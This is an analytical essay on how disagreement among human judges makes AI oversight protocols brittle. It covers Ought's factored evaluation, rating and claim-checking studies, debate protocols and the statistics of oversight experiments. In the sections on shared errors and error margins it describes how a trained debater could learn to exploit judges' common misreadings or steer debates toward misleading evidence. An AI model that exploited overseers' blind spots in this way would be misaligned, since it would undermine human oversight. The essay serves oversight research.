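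Judges who reason equally well may still disagree because they started from different beliefs. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim is true and B thinks there is a 60% chance, both may read a quotation that they consider twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. Bayes's rule doubles the odds for each of them, which takes A to 46% and B to 75%. Neither has made a mistake, but they reach opposite verdicts if the threshold is 50%. Recording each judge's credence before and after the evidence would show whether the starting gap predicts the final one. The median of 50% that Ought found for claims without evidence does not rule out different starting beliefs, because individual judges could have been well above or below it.

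No agreement figure can separate these causes, as Chen and colleagues found by accident. They asked a language model to lengthen sentences without changing how much the sentences claimed, and had three annotators check the results. The model often added phrases such as "as is well known", which claim something extra. In 67.4% of 46 pairs, most annotators thought one sentence claimed more than the other. After a filter removed such phrases, that share fell to 10.9%, but agreement barely changed, from 0.601 to 0.572.

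The disagreement now had a different cause. The instructions did not say whether describing something more precisely makes a sentence claim more. One annotator thought it did and applied that view consistently, giving that answer for 32 of the 46 new pairs, while the other two did so for only three. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the same annotator had agreed with the others 87.7% of the time on the main set of sentences.

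### Two claims from Ought's experiment

Ought used two false claims to explain why its judges accepted arguments they should have rejected. One was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as a movie about "slumming brats". But the critic meant immature adults in their twenties, and the review mentioned, for instance, that one was a college graduate.

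The main problem here is missing context. Ought described claims that are more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. A judge who answered 65% after reading only the quotations had therefore done the task correctly, and would probably give the same answer if shown the same step a month later.

The quotations were also ambiguous, which could have made careful judges disagree. "Kids" and "brats" could be literal descriptions of teenagers or insulting descriptions of adults, and the quotations don't show which. Prior belief could then determine which reading a judge chose, since one who thinks of student protesters as teenagers would probably take the words literally. Telling every judge about the college graduate would test both explanations at once, because it would supply the missing context and rule out the literal reading for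 at least one activist.

The necessary context was hard to fit into 200 characters of quotations. Sometimes 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the relevant remarks were scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

The other claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad that the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. The four supporting subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statement about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

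None of these subclaims specifies what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. Judges could notice this omission without the rest of the review, so missing context is a weaker explanation here than it is for the activists. Ought's explanation is that the judges overlooked a leap in the argument, which would make this a shared error.

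The judges may also have disagreed because the task was ambiguous. Ought asked how likely the root claim was if the subclaims were true, not whether it followed from them. Two of the four subclaims are about the film's political content, so a reader could reasonably guess that this was what pleased the reviewer. One judge might answer 75% because the guess is a good one, while another might answer 30% because nobody has shown it to be true. Ought could have tested this by asking the judges which subclaim stated what the reviewer was glad about. Judges who could not name one but kept their high credence would have been guessing deliberately, while those who lowered it would have overlooked that no subclaim stated this.

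Ought's staff also looked for the causes of the 21 wrong verdicts under this setting, nine of which accepted false claims and 12 of which rejected true ones. A verdict could have several causes. Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence in eight of the nine false claims, and individual steps were too complex in eight. Figurative or ambiguous evidence contributed to three of these errors. Among the 12 rejected true claims, evidence that was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree contributed to six errors, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight.

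The staff also decided that three of the nine "false" claims were not necessarily false and that the truth of five of the 12 "true" ones was ambiguous. The ground truth was therefore in doubt for eight of the 21 claims, and some of what Ought counted as error may have been reasonable disagreement with an expert.

The staff knew the correct answers when they assigned these causes, and they did not test the causes with experiments such as repeating or rewording steps. They were also explaining why verdicts were wrong, not why judges disagreed, and most judges had agreed on the nine false claims. The analysis is therefore better evidence about shared errors than about the wide spread of credences that made Ought's method brittle.

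### Common-sense statements

Ought's judges assessed unfamiliar arguments about films, so they might agree much more about ordinary matters. In 2024, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania published a study of how far people share common sense. They collected 4,407 short statements that someone had presented as self-evident or hoped others would accept. According to Nguyen and colleagues, whose later paper reuses the data, the statements came from news reports, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms, two collections made for AI research, and two sets written by online participants.

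The researchers recruited the 2,046 raters, all English-speaking residents of the United States, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 50 random statements, and each statement received about 23 ratings. Raters said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) reports how people rated several statements. Of 22 people, 19 agreed that "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 21 thought most others would. Even with 19 of 22 agreeing, only 75% of the possible pairs of raters gave the same answer. People were far more divided over "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Twelve of 21 agreed with it, so a randomly chosen pair would disagree slightly more often than not.

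Adding raters would measure the split on such a statement more precisely but would not reduce it. With 21 raters, a result of 57% is compatible with anything from about 36% to 78% agreement in the wider population, so the majority could be on either side. With 1,000 raters the majority would probably be clear, but any two raters might still be as likely to disagree as before.

Nguyen and colleagues score each statement by combining consensus and awareness. Consensus is 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the share of people who agree, so it is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The score is the square root of consensus times awareness. The statement about running a country has a consensus of 0.73 and an awareness of 0.95, so its score is 0.83.

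Agreement was 9.38 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for statements that other participants had classified as facts than for those classified as opinions. People also agreed more about the physical world than about society, and more about literal statements than about figures of speech. These differences fit the idea that unclear claims cause disagreement, but the gap between facts and opinions is so small that much of the disagreement would remain even if judges saw only factual claims.

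Nguyen and colleagues split the raters into two random halves and scored every statement in each half. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.60, which they interpret as evidence that people's beliefs differ. Small samples must account for part of the disagreement, though. Each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, and random groups that small would give somewhat different scores even if everyone had a stable opinion. A standard correction for doubling the number of ratings puts the reliability of the full scores at about 0.75.

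In a Penn Today article republished by Knowledge at Wharton, Whiting said that age, education and political leaning did not significantly affect how close a rater's common sense was to other people's. Social perceptiveness, the ability to understand what others are thinking, did. The lack of a significant effect from the first three is weaker evidence against the influence of background and prior belief than it seems, because two groups can be equally close to the majority on average and still disagree with each other about particular statements.

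Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who shared whole sets of beliefs. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, an article by Watts's laboratory, most of these groups were either small or agreed on few statements. Liu (2024) reports in the slides *Whiting and Watts (2024)* that only about 8% of people shared the same beliefs about a quarter of the statements. That estimate covers 50 selected statements and relies mostly on predictions, because the actual ratings cover only about 1% of the possible pairings of people and statements. According to Liu, the researchers thought the true figure was probably lower.

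In a protocol that requires every step to pass, people who mostly agree about single claims may therefore rarely agree about a long list of them. But the raters in this study relied on their own beliefs, whereas a judge in an oversight experiment usually has evidence to read. Some of the statements are also matters of taste or morality, which experimenters would not normally ask a judge to rule on.

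Carelessness among online workers could explain some of this disagreement, so Kejriwal and colleagues compared two settings. In a laboratory, a small group labelled questions about everyday situations. On Mechanical Turk, workers labelled 2,000 short sentences such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible. The researchers found similar amounts of level and pattern noise in both. The questions differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the setting, but the laboratory's better working conditions evidently did not remove the disagreement.

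This noise also affected test-takers' scores. Estimates of human performance changed by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates for ChatGPT by more than 4%, depending on the labels. Nguyen and colleagues cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the supposedly correct labels in such tests.

### Claims checked against a text

The judgments closest to those in Ought's experiment come from studies in which people check claims against written evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research needed such judgments to test VeriTrail, a method for detecting claims that a language model has made up. They had a system answer 20 questions using a collection of 1,479 news articles, then extracted 560 factual claims from its answers.

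Metropolitansky and Larson recruited four annotators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They gave six candidates a screening test of 42 claims and kept the four who did well enough. They gave these four detailed feedback after the test and again partway through the work. For each claim, the annotators searched nine or ten articles and decided whether the articles supported it, refuted it, conflicted or contained too little evidence. They could also say that they did not understand the claim, or mark a label as uncertain, and they quoted their evidence. One of the authors labelled all the claims as a fifth annotator.

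Krippendorff's alpha for the five labelers was 0.49 overall, 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which nobody reported uncertainty, and 0.38 for the rest. People evidently have some sense of which claims will cause disagreement. But even when all five were sure of their labels, they still disagreed on some claims, so a protocol that sends only the uncertain steps to extra judges would miss some of the contested ones.

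The uncertainty reports do not show why people disagreed. The instructions said people might be unsure whether the evidence was strong enough or whether they had understood the claim correctly, but people marked both kinds of uncertainty the same way in the spreadsheet. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims, they attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people had read the claim or the evidence, but they did not report how many there were of each.

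They compare their results with *AmbiFC*, a 2024 study by Glockner and colleagues in which at least five annotators per claim decided whether a passage supported it. Alpha was 0.55 for claims annotators were certain about and 0.21 for claims they were not certain about. Agreement was lower even though the passages had at most 20 sentences, far less than nine or ten news articles, so giving judges less to read does not guarantee more agreement. The difference might also come from the screening, the feedback or the choice of claims.

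Despite an alpha of 0.49, the majority label became the final label for 81% of claims. For another 13%, the nine or ten articles were not enough and the author had to consult other articles. For the remaining 6% or so, there was no majority, or the author decided that the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. The author was also one of the five annotators, so the final labels were not an independent check on the majority's verdicts. A better check used answers and summaries from an earlier project, which other people had already verified. These supported 79 of the claims, and the new labels agreed on 78. But that check covered only supported claims, so it is weak evidence of whether the annotators could catch false ones.

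Chen and colleagues found higher agreement on a narrower task. Their three annotators compared two versions of a scientific statement and decided whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. A typical edit might extend a result from one river basin to all basins, or remove a word such as "may". Across 478 pairs, two annotators gave the same answer 85.2% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.776.

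Agreement varied widely between kinds of edit. The annotators agreed on every pair in which only the formatting had changed, and 95.8% of the time when a quantifier had become stronger, as when "some" becomes "all". For sentences with an added elaboration, agreement was only 40.4%. The people and the instructions were the same throughout, so these differences must come from the items. How much judges disagree therefore depends partly on the claims, and an experimenter can raise or lower overall agreement by choosing different ones.

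### Which figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are within one study, such as alpha for claims with and without reported uncertainty, or agreement on different kinds of edit. The judges, labels and instructions stay the same, so fewer other things could explain a difference in agreement. Comparing VeriTrail with AmbiFC is less safe but still reasonable, because both used alpha and had people check claims against a text.

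Comparing Chen and colleagues' kappa of 0.776 with VeriTrail's alpha of 0.49 is more misleading. Differences in chance agreement are a bigger problem than differences between the formulas, since Fleiss's kappa and alpha give nearly the same result for plain categories and a large sample. Chen and colleagues' figures imply chance agreement of about 34%, as if annotators had used three answers about equally often. In VeriTrail, 74% of the final labels were "fully supported". If annotators had used two labels in a 74:26 split, chance agreement would have been about 62%, and an alpha of 0.49 would correspond to raw agreement of about 80%. On that rough estimate, raw agreement in the two studies differed by only about five percentage points.

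The common-sense results cannot be compared directly with other measures of agreement. A correlation of 0.60 between the average opinions of two groups does not show how often two people agree, and a score that includes predictions about other people does not measure only agreement. The statements about running a country and about showing up are useful examples, but two statements out of 4,407 cannot represent the rest.

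None of these comparisons includes Ought's judges yet. Alpha would probably differ depending on whether it was calculated from their credences or from the verdicts based on them, and only the alpha for verdicts would be comparable with VeriTrail's. A lower alpha for Ought would still not show that its participants were worse judges, because VeriTrail's annotators had passed a test and could search whole articles, while Ought's judges could read only a few hundred characters.

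## How disagreement makes a judging protocol brittle

Ought traced the brittleness of its method to disagreement among its judges. The reasoning applies to any protocol that builds a verdict out of small human judgments:

1. A protocol calculates its verdict on an argument from people's judgments of the steps.
2. People who judge the same step often disagree.
3. The rule that combines their judgments can turn modest disagreement about steps into large disagreement about verdicts.
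4. Without known answers, nobody can find out which rule gives the most accurate verdicts.
5. A verdict may therefore depend more on the choice of rule than on the quality of the argument.

Factored evaluation fits the first premise by design. In debate, one judge's choice is the verdict, so disagreement matters even more directly.

Ought's data and the studies of people checking claims against a text are strong evidence that judges disagree, but a disagreement can change the verdict on a step only if the judges' credences fall on both sides of the threshold. A protocol's brittleness also depends on what it does when a step fails.

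### When every step has to pass

Suppose a protocol uses the weakest-link rule with one judge per step, judges wrongly reject a valid step with probability q, and their errors are independent. A true claim that rests on n valid steps then passes with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If judges reject each valid step with probability q = 20%, a valid five-step argument passes 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time, so they reject two thirds of the true claims argued this way. A ten-step argument passes 11% of the time, and a twenty-step argument 1%.

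Disagreement about the verdict also grows at first as arguments get longer. Two judges of the same valid step give different answers 32% of the time, while two separate panels give different verdicts on the five-step argument 44% of the time. With twenty steps, the panels disagree only 2% of the time, because both reject almost everything. Agreement between panels is therefore weak evidence that a rule works.

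The weakest-link rule catches false claims. Suppose a false claim rests on four valid steps and one invalid step, and judges misjudge each step 20% of the time. The claim passes with probability 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 8%. If half of all claims are true, 80% of the accepted claims are true, the same precision a single judge would reach on one-step arguments. Wrongful rejections of the four valid steps remove true and false claims in equal proportion, so they reduce recall without affecting precision. A developer who cares mainly about precision, as Ought did, might accept lower recall for short arguments, but the protocol would accept almost no arguments of twenty steps.

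More judges can solve this problem if a majority decides each step. With seven independent judges, a valid step fails only if at least four of them reject it, which happens 3.3% of the time. The true five-step argument then passes about 84% of the time and the false one about 3%. A true twenty-step argument passes only 51% of the time with seven judges per step, but 92% of the time with 15. Longer arguments need more judges per step, but the number of judges needed rises much more slowly than the number of steps.

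Changing the rule for combining steps can also help. If three accepted steps out of five were enough, a true argument would pass 94% of the time with only one judge per step, but the false claim with one invalid step would pass 85% of the time. This rule makes sense if the five steps are separate pieces of evidence for a conclusion, but not if they form a chain, where one invalid step breaks the whole argument.

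### When one low credence is enough

Adding judges helps only under some rules for combining their judgments. Under the 1st-percentile rule, which fitted Ought's depth-2 trees best, one very sceptical judge anywhere in a tree could cause the whole claim to be rejected.

Those trees had about 32 judgments each. If each judgment independently has a 2.7% chance of causing Ought's rule to reject a true claim, the rule accepts the claim with probability 0.973³², or about 42%. This matches the 10 of 24 true claims that the rule accepted, but only because the 2.7% was calculated from that result. The calculation shows that such a rule can reject most true claims even when judges rarely give a very low credence.

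The table applies the two rules to the same imaginary judges. In 20% of cases, a judge gives a valid step a credence below 50%, and in 2.7% of cases the credence is low enough to make the argument fail. The percentages in the table are the chances that a true five-step argument passes.

| Judges per step | Majority decides each step | Lowest credence decides each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 87% |
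| 3 | 58% | 66% |
| 7 | 84% | 38% |
| 15 | 98% | 13% |

Under the lowest-credence rule, adding judges makes a claim less likely to pass. Ought's rule accepted one of 25 false claims, which would imply that each judgment in a false claim's tree had about a 10% chance of getting the claim rejected. The same model predicts that 65% of true claims and 20% of false ones would pass with half as many judgments, but only 17% and 0.2% with twice as many. A team that recruited extra judges to make its results more reliable would therefore have made its standard much stricter, perhaps without noticing.

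These predictions are rough, partly because there was only one accepted false claim to estimate from. The low credences may also have clustered on a few unclear steps, in which case extra judges would lead to the rejection of fewer of the other true claims than the table shows.

A very large panel would not fix the 1st-percentile rule either. If 2.7% of all judges give a valid step a credence below the threshold, the 1st percentile of a sufficiently large panel also falls below it, and the step fails every time. Both the median and the 1st percentile become more stable as the panel grows, but the median settles near the credence of a typical judge and the 1st percentile near that of the most sceptical judges.

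### Arguments that depend on every step

A few mistaken judgments can overturn some conclusions but not others. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* and build a debate protocol around it. In their example, an AI system called Alice claims that a statistical assumption in its social science research is justified. Everyone accepts that the claim is true if most correct, published papers support it. Alice lists the papers and says which ones support the claim.

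Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion. If she lists 66 supporting papers, her claim is false only if at least 17 of them don't support the conclusion. In that case, an opposing AI system called Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper by checking one of the 66 at random. But if she lists only 50, one bad paper is enough to make her claim false, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

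The measure, called fractional block sensitivity, comes from the theory of computation. To calculate it, Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. With 66 supporting papers, a weight of 1/17 each is enough, so the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4, but with 50, each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. If all n steps have to hold, each step needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is n. The weakest-link rule therefore gives an argument the highest sensitivity possible for its number of steps.

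In the protocol, Alice divides the claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and Alice has to divide that one. After d rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. If Alice's original claim was false, Bob has at least a 1 in ρᵈ chance of catching her. With three rounds and a limit of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64, so the debaters can run the protocol a few hundred times and be nearly certain of the result. If each claim depended on all of its 99 subclaims, the minimum would be 1 in 970,299.

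Li and colleagues are suspicious of sensitive arguments that rely on fuzzy human judgments, and think it natural to forbid them. Their proofs do not model disagreement, because they treat the human answer to each final question as correct by definition. But the connection to disagreement is easy to infer. If reversing one answer reverses the conclusion, then two judges who disagree only about that answer will reach opposite conclusions.

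An honest Alice also loses under this protocol if she can find only a sensitive argument. This is a serious restriction, because every step matters in many good arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed an earlier protocol with the same requirement. That protocol rejects sensitive arguments to err on the side of safety, but Alice needs only one stable argument to win. To argue that a change to a computer program works, for example, she could supply many tests that together make this likely, even if Bob doubts each one.

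Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, reach a similar restriction for a protocol without a second debater. They show how a person could verify a long computation by one untrusted AI system, as long as the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers in it are wrong. If more than 5% of the answers would have to be wrong to change the result, 60 random checks of a false result will find at least one wrong answer more than 95% of the time, whether the computation used a thousand answers or a million. They also cite a proof that no such shortcut works for all computations. When the result depends on every answer, a verifier may have to check them all.

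They do not see this as much of a loss, because they think people make mistakes so often that a result which depends on every human answer is "not very meaningful" anyway. They suggest making fragile computations robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote makes each step less likely to fail by accident, and rephrasing may help when the wording caused the error. With either fix, the result still depends on every step in the chain rather than on separate pieces of evidence.

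### Choosing a rule without an answer key

A developer who uses Ought's method on questions without known answers cannot compare rules as Ought did, but there are other ways to choose.

One option is to tune the rule on questions with known answers and then apply it to the rest. This works if judges make similar errors on both sets, which is doubtful. Questions with known answers are probably clearer on average, so judges may disagree less about them. The steps in the arguments may differ too, because an AI system that has learned to win will argue differently from the human experts in an early experiment.

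Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes that come closer to the intended use. Researchers could choose tasks that a specialist can check easily but a non-specialist cannot, or research problems that people solved only after an AI system's training data ends. Both provide known answers for difficult judgments. The rule would still have to work on questions that no specialist can check, and nobody could directly confirm that it did.

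A developer could also have different judges assess the same steps and see which rule leads them to the same verdict most often. This test needs no answer key and would have exposed much of the instability in Ought's results. But a rule that rejects every argument would produce perfect agreement, so consistency cannot be the only criterion.

A developer can therefore tune a rule without ground truth, either on substitute questions or for consistency, but both methods may fail in ways that are hard to notice.

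Whether the rule matters more than the argument depends on how well judges can tell valid steps from invalid ones. With seven judges per step, each right 80% of the time, a majority rule accepts the true five-step argument 81 percentage points more often than the false one. Switching to the lowest-credence rule lowers acceptance of the true argument by 46 points, so the argument still matters more than the rule. The rule could matter more in Ought's experiment, where switching between two of the three settings doubled the share of true claims accepted. Under the stricter of those two settings, true claims were accepted only nine points more often than false ones.

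### Random errors and shared ones

The main reply to the brittleness argument is that disagreement averages out. This is correct for scatter, meaning differences between judges that have no common direction. Seven judges raised the true argument's chance of passing from 33% to 84%, and more judges would bring it close to 100%. During training, a developer might not need several judges per step. Occasional unlucky verdicts would slow an AI system's learning, but honest arguments would still win more often than dishonest ones over thousands of debates.

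Adding judges does not correct errors that all of them share. Suppose that judges never disagree but all wrongly reject the same fifth of valid steps. Each judge accepts 80% of valid steps, so an argument made of five randomly chosen valid steps passes 33% of the time, however many judges there are.

Even rare shared errors limit what averaging can achieve. If all judges wrongly reject the same 5% of valid steps, no panel can accept more than 77% of true five-step arguments or 36% of true twenty-step ones. The way an argument is presented may be one source of such errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 participants in which changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

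Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors are the central difficulty in supervising AI systems that do safety research. They are concerned with fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgments of them are systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy but people do it well, whereas deciding whether an experiment shows that an AI system is honest may be both fuzzy and hard to supervise. They give the historical example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of those physicists would have agreed closely, and adding more of them would not have corrected their shared error.

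Training can expose judges to more arguments that trigger errors they share. If a developer rewards an AI system for arguments that people accept, the system learns to avoid the flaws that people notice, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones that people miss. The system can learn to exploit a shared error, such as most judges misreading a certain kind of quotation. Scatter among judges' verdicts gives it less to exploit, because it cannot learn to produce an argument that depends on a judge's random inattention.

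Bowkis and colleagues point out that most oversight protocols assume one person can judge each part of a divided task clearly and correctly, but they expect experts to disagree about some parts too. They still think dividing the task is worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say it is an open question whether that holds for safety research.

They also worry about what happens when a protocol recombines the parts. Ten research papers might each give evidence that an AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Together they look reassuring, but if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. If three lines of evidence each have a 20% chance of being misleading, the chance that all three mislead is 0.8% if their errors are unrelated and 20% if the errors all come from one assumption.

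This weakens the defence that Li and colleagues offer. An argument from 66 papers out of 99 still holds if up to 16 of them fail separately, but one faulty assumption could affect all 66. Bob will find the fault quickly if the human judge can recognise it, because any paper he picks will have it. But if the judge shares the assumption, the judge will approve every paper Bob picks.

### How debate theory treats the judge

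Mathematical work on debate usually treats human judgment as an oracle, a device that answers questions without revealing how it reached its answers. In the simplest version, the same question always gets the same answer, so disagreement cannot arise. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, also study a version in which each question has a fixed probability of getting a "yes", and the oracle draws a new answer each time the question is asked.

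One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher gives Alice a plan that includes leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. When Alice reaches a doubtful study, she has to predict how likely a person is to call it flawed, for instance 75%, rather than simply call it flawed herself. Bob follows her work and can stop her at any step he thinks she got wrong. If he stops her at this study, human raters assess only that study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

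The question here is what people think, so if they split 75 to 25, that split is the right answer and their disagreement is no longer a defect. The protocol also saves a lot of human work, since people judge only the step that Bob disputes.

Small differences in judgment can add up over a long task, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit how much these differences may affect the outcome. If no question's probability of a "yes" changes by more than δ, the probability that the whole computation ends in "yes" must change by less than K × δ, where K is a constant. K can be very large for a chain in which every step must pass. A hundred-step argument always passes if judges accept each step with certainty, but it passes only 37% of the time if they accept each step with a probability of 99%. A change of one percentage point per step has moved the result by 63 points, so K has to exceed 63.

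The number of human answers the protocol needs grows with the square of K. Taken literally, the published version requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even when K is 1. That number comes from constants in a mathematical proof, and a practical version would probably need far fewer. But the number would still grow with K², so the protocol saves effort only for tasks that are not very sensitive to small changes in judgment. Li and colleagues arrived at much the same restriction in a different way.

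Within those limits, the protocol guarantees that an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, and that a false claim passes at most 40% of the time. Repeating the protocol widens this gap. If Alice has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent runs, she wins most of them about 98% of the time. This is the mathematical version of the argument that scatter averages out.

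The protocol does not correct errors that raters share, because the proof takes the human answers as its standard. If 90% of raters would wrongly conclude from Ought's quotations about "kids" and "brats" that the activists were in high school, Alice should predict 90%, and Bob has no grounds to object. The protocol then repeats the raters' mistake even though it is working as intended. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible in many ways. They leave open whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions, or to a random selection of them.

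### Allowing for wrong answers in unknown places

One proposal for handling such errors assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overturn any human answers he likes, up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited abilities, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would survive every set of errors of that size. This holds whether a wrong answer comes from one careless judge or from a mistake that everyone makes.

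Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn ten answers. He can break a single five-step chain by overturning one step. If a claim had eleven chains that shared no steps, each sufficient to prove it, at least one would remain intact, but few real claims have that much separate support.

How often people are right depends heavily on which questions are counted. They may be right about 99% of the claims they normally meet, but debaters influence which claim a debate ends on. If quotations with figurative insults mislead most readers, a dishonest debater can learn to steer every debate towards such a quotation. People could then be wrong about nearly all the questions that debates put to them.

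Counting over too wide a range of questions also gives Bob too much power. The questions that bear on one film are a tiny fraction of all the questions anyone could ask. If Bob can choose which answers to overturn after hearing Alice's claim, he could reject every answer that supports it and still overturn well under 1% of all answers. A sensible range would have to stay close to the questions that come up in debates. Developers can observe those questions once they have trained the debaters, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly.

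It is also unclear how anyone could measure ε, because nobody has correct answers to compare with people's answers on the questions that most need oversight. Researchers could give each question in a sample to a team of specialists with plenty of time, then count how often ordinary judges answered differently. This would reveal errors that come from haste or lack of knowledge but miss any that the specialists also make, and Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared errors in safety research.

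Developers could instead raise the error margin ε until debates stop producing useful results, then lower it slightly. This gives the widest margin that still leaves a working protocol, which is better than having no margin. But this method doesn't measure how often people are wrong. If the true error rate is 5% and debates stop being useful once ε exceeds 2%, developers will choose a margin below 2% and have no way of knowing that it is too small.

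*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe to use. The developer would argue that the share of the system's own answers that are wrong, ε, is small, and that the system works in a low-stakes setting where errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The sketch acknowledges that individually harmless errors could still add up to serious harm, and that other methods might be needed to catch them. Shared errors by human judges seem more likely than random ones to cause this kind of harm, because they can teach a system to repeat the same mistake, while the effects of random errors partly cancel out.

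## What disagreement does to the results of an experiment

Even when a protocol helps judges reach the truth, the differences among them can be so large that an experiment doesn't detect the improvement. A useless protocol can also look effective because of which judges happened to be chosen.

### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time without a protocol and 70% of the time with it. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, called the test's power, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If all judgments are independent, each condition needs

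n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgments, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and 7.85 follows from the 80% and the 5%. For 60% and 70%, n is about 353. For 60% and 65%, it is about 1,470.

Judgments are rarely independent, because each judge usually gives several. If some judges are better than others, ten judgments from one person provide less information about a protocol than one judgment from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the required number of judgments, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per judge and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same judge. With ten judgments per judge and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each condition needs about 670 judgments, which takes 67 judges instead of 35.

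Even a correlation of 0.1 implies large differences in the judges' ability. If average accuracy is 65%, their true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, so roughly one judge in six does no better than chance.

Collecting more judgments from the same people soon adds little information. Judgments from k people carry no more information than k/ρ independent judgments, where ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. The limit for 30 people is therefore 300 when ρ is 0.1. It helps more to have everyone judge in both conditions, because a good judge then raises both averages. About 32 people making ten judgments in each condition would be enough in this example, provided the protocol helps them all equally. If it helps some people and misleads others, estimating the average effect precisely requires more judges.

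The number of claims also limits the sample, however many judgments are collected. Ought collected 1,552 judgments at depth 2, but its rule combined them into only 49 verdicts. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 (33 of 51 verdicts correct) and 0.69 at depth 2 (34 of 49). If the two depths used separate sets of trees, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14 to +23 percentage points, and detecting a real difference of four points would take about 2,200 trees per depth.

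Ought used the same trees at both depths, which reduces the number of trees needed to compare them. If a fifth of the trees got a correct verdict at one depth and a wrong one at the other, about 980 trees would be enough. That is still 20 times as many as Ought had, so its results can't show whether the extra layer helped.

A sample can also be large enough for one comparison and too small for another. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer four questions each on law, medicine or the grammar of an artificial language, with help from GPT-3.5. They chose the sample size to test whether people with the model's help would be more accurate than the model alone. Instead, the model alone was more accurate, at 75% compared with 71%, and the difference was statistically significant.

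Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73% and the others 69%, and the researchers found no overall benefit from the arguments. But each group gave only 384 judgments, and detecting a four-point difference takes about 2,000 per group. This comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about nine points or more, so the arguments may well have helped by a useful amount.

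The researchers had also planned to estimate how much participants and questions varied, but some of their statistical models failed to produce a stable estimate. Each person made only four judgments, which is little data for estimating that person's ability. The researchers therefore also reported simpler analyses that treat every judgment as independent.

### When the reference answers are wrong

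These calculations assume that the experimenters know the right answers. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time with a protocol and 60% without it, but 10% of the reference answers are wrong at random. On a true-or-false question, a judge is marked correct when the judge and the reference answer are both right or both wrong. Measured accuracy is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% with the protocol and 58% without it, so the true gap of 20 points appears as 16.

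If a share e of the answers is wrong at random, the gap between conditions is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and detecting the smaller gap takes a larger sample. With 10% wrong answers, the test of 60% against 70% needs about 570 independent judgments per condition instead of 353. If each person makes ten judgments and these have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs about 1,090 judgments per condition.

Judges who enter the wrong answer by accident blur the result in the same way. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In four, the participant seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant.

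Ought's reference answers were probably less than 90% reliable. Its staff doubted eight of the 49 answers, five marked true and three marked false, and Ought's rule had given the opposite answer on all eight. If the rule was right each time, its accuracy at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% was 73% rather than 57%.

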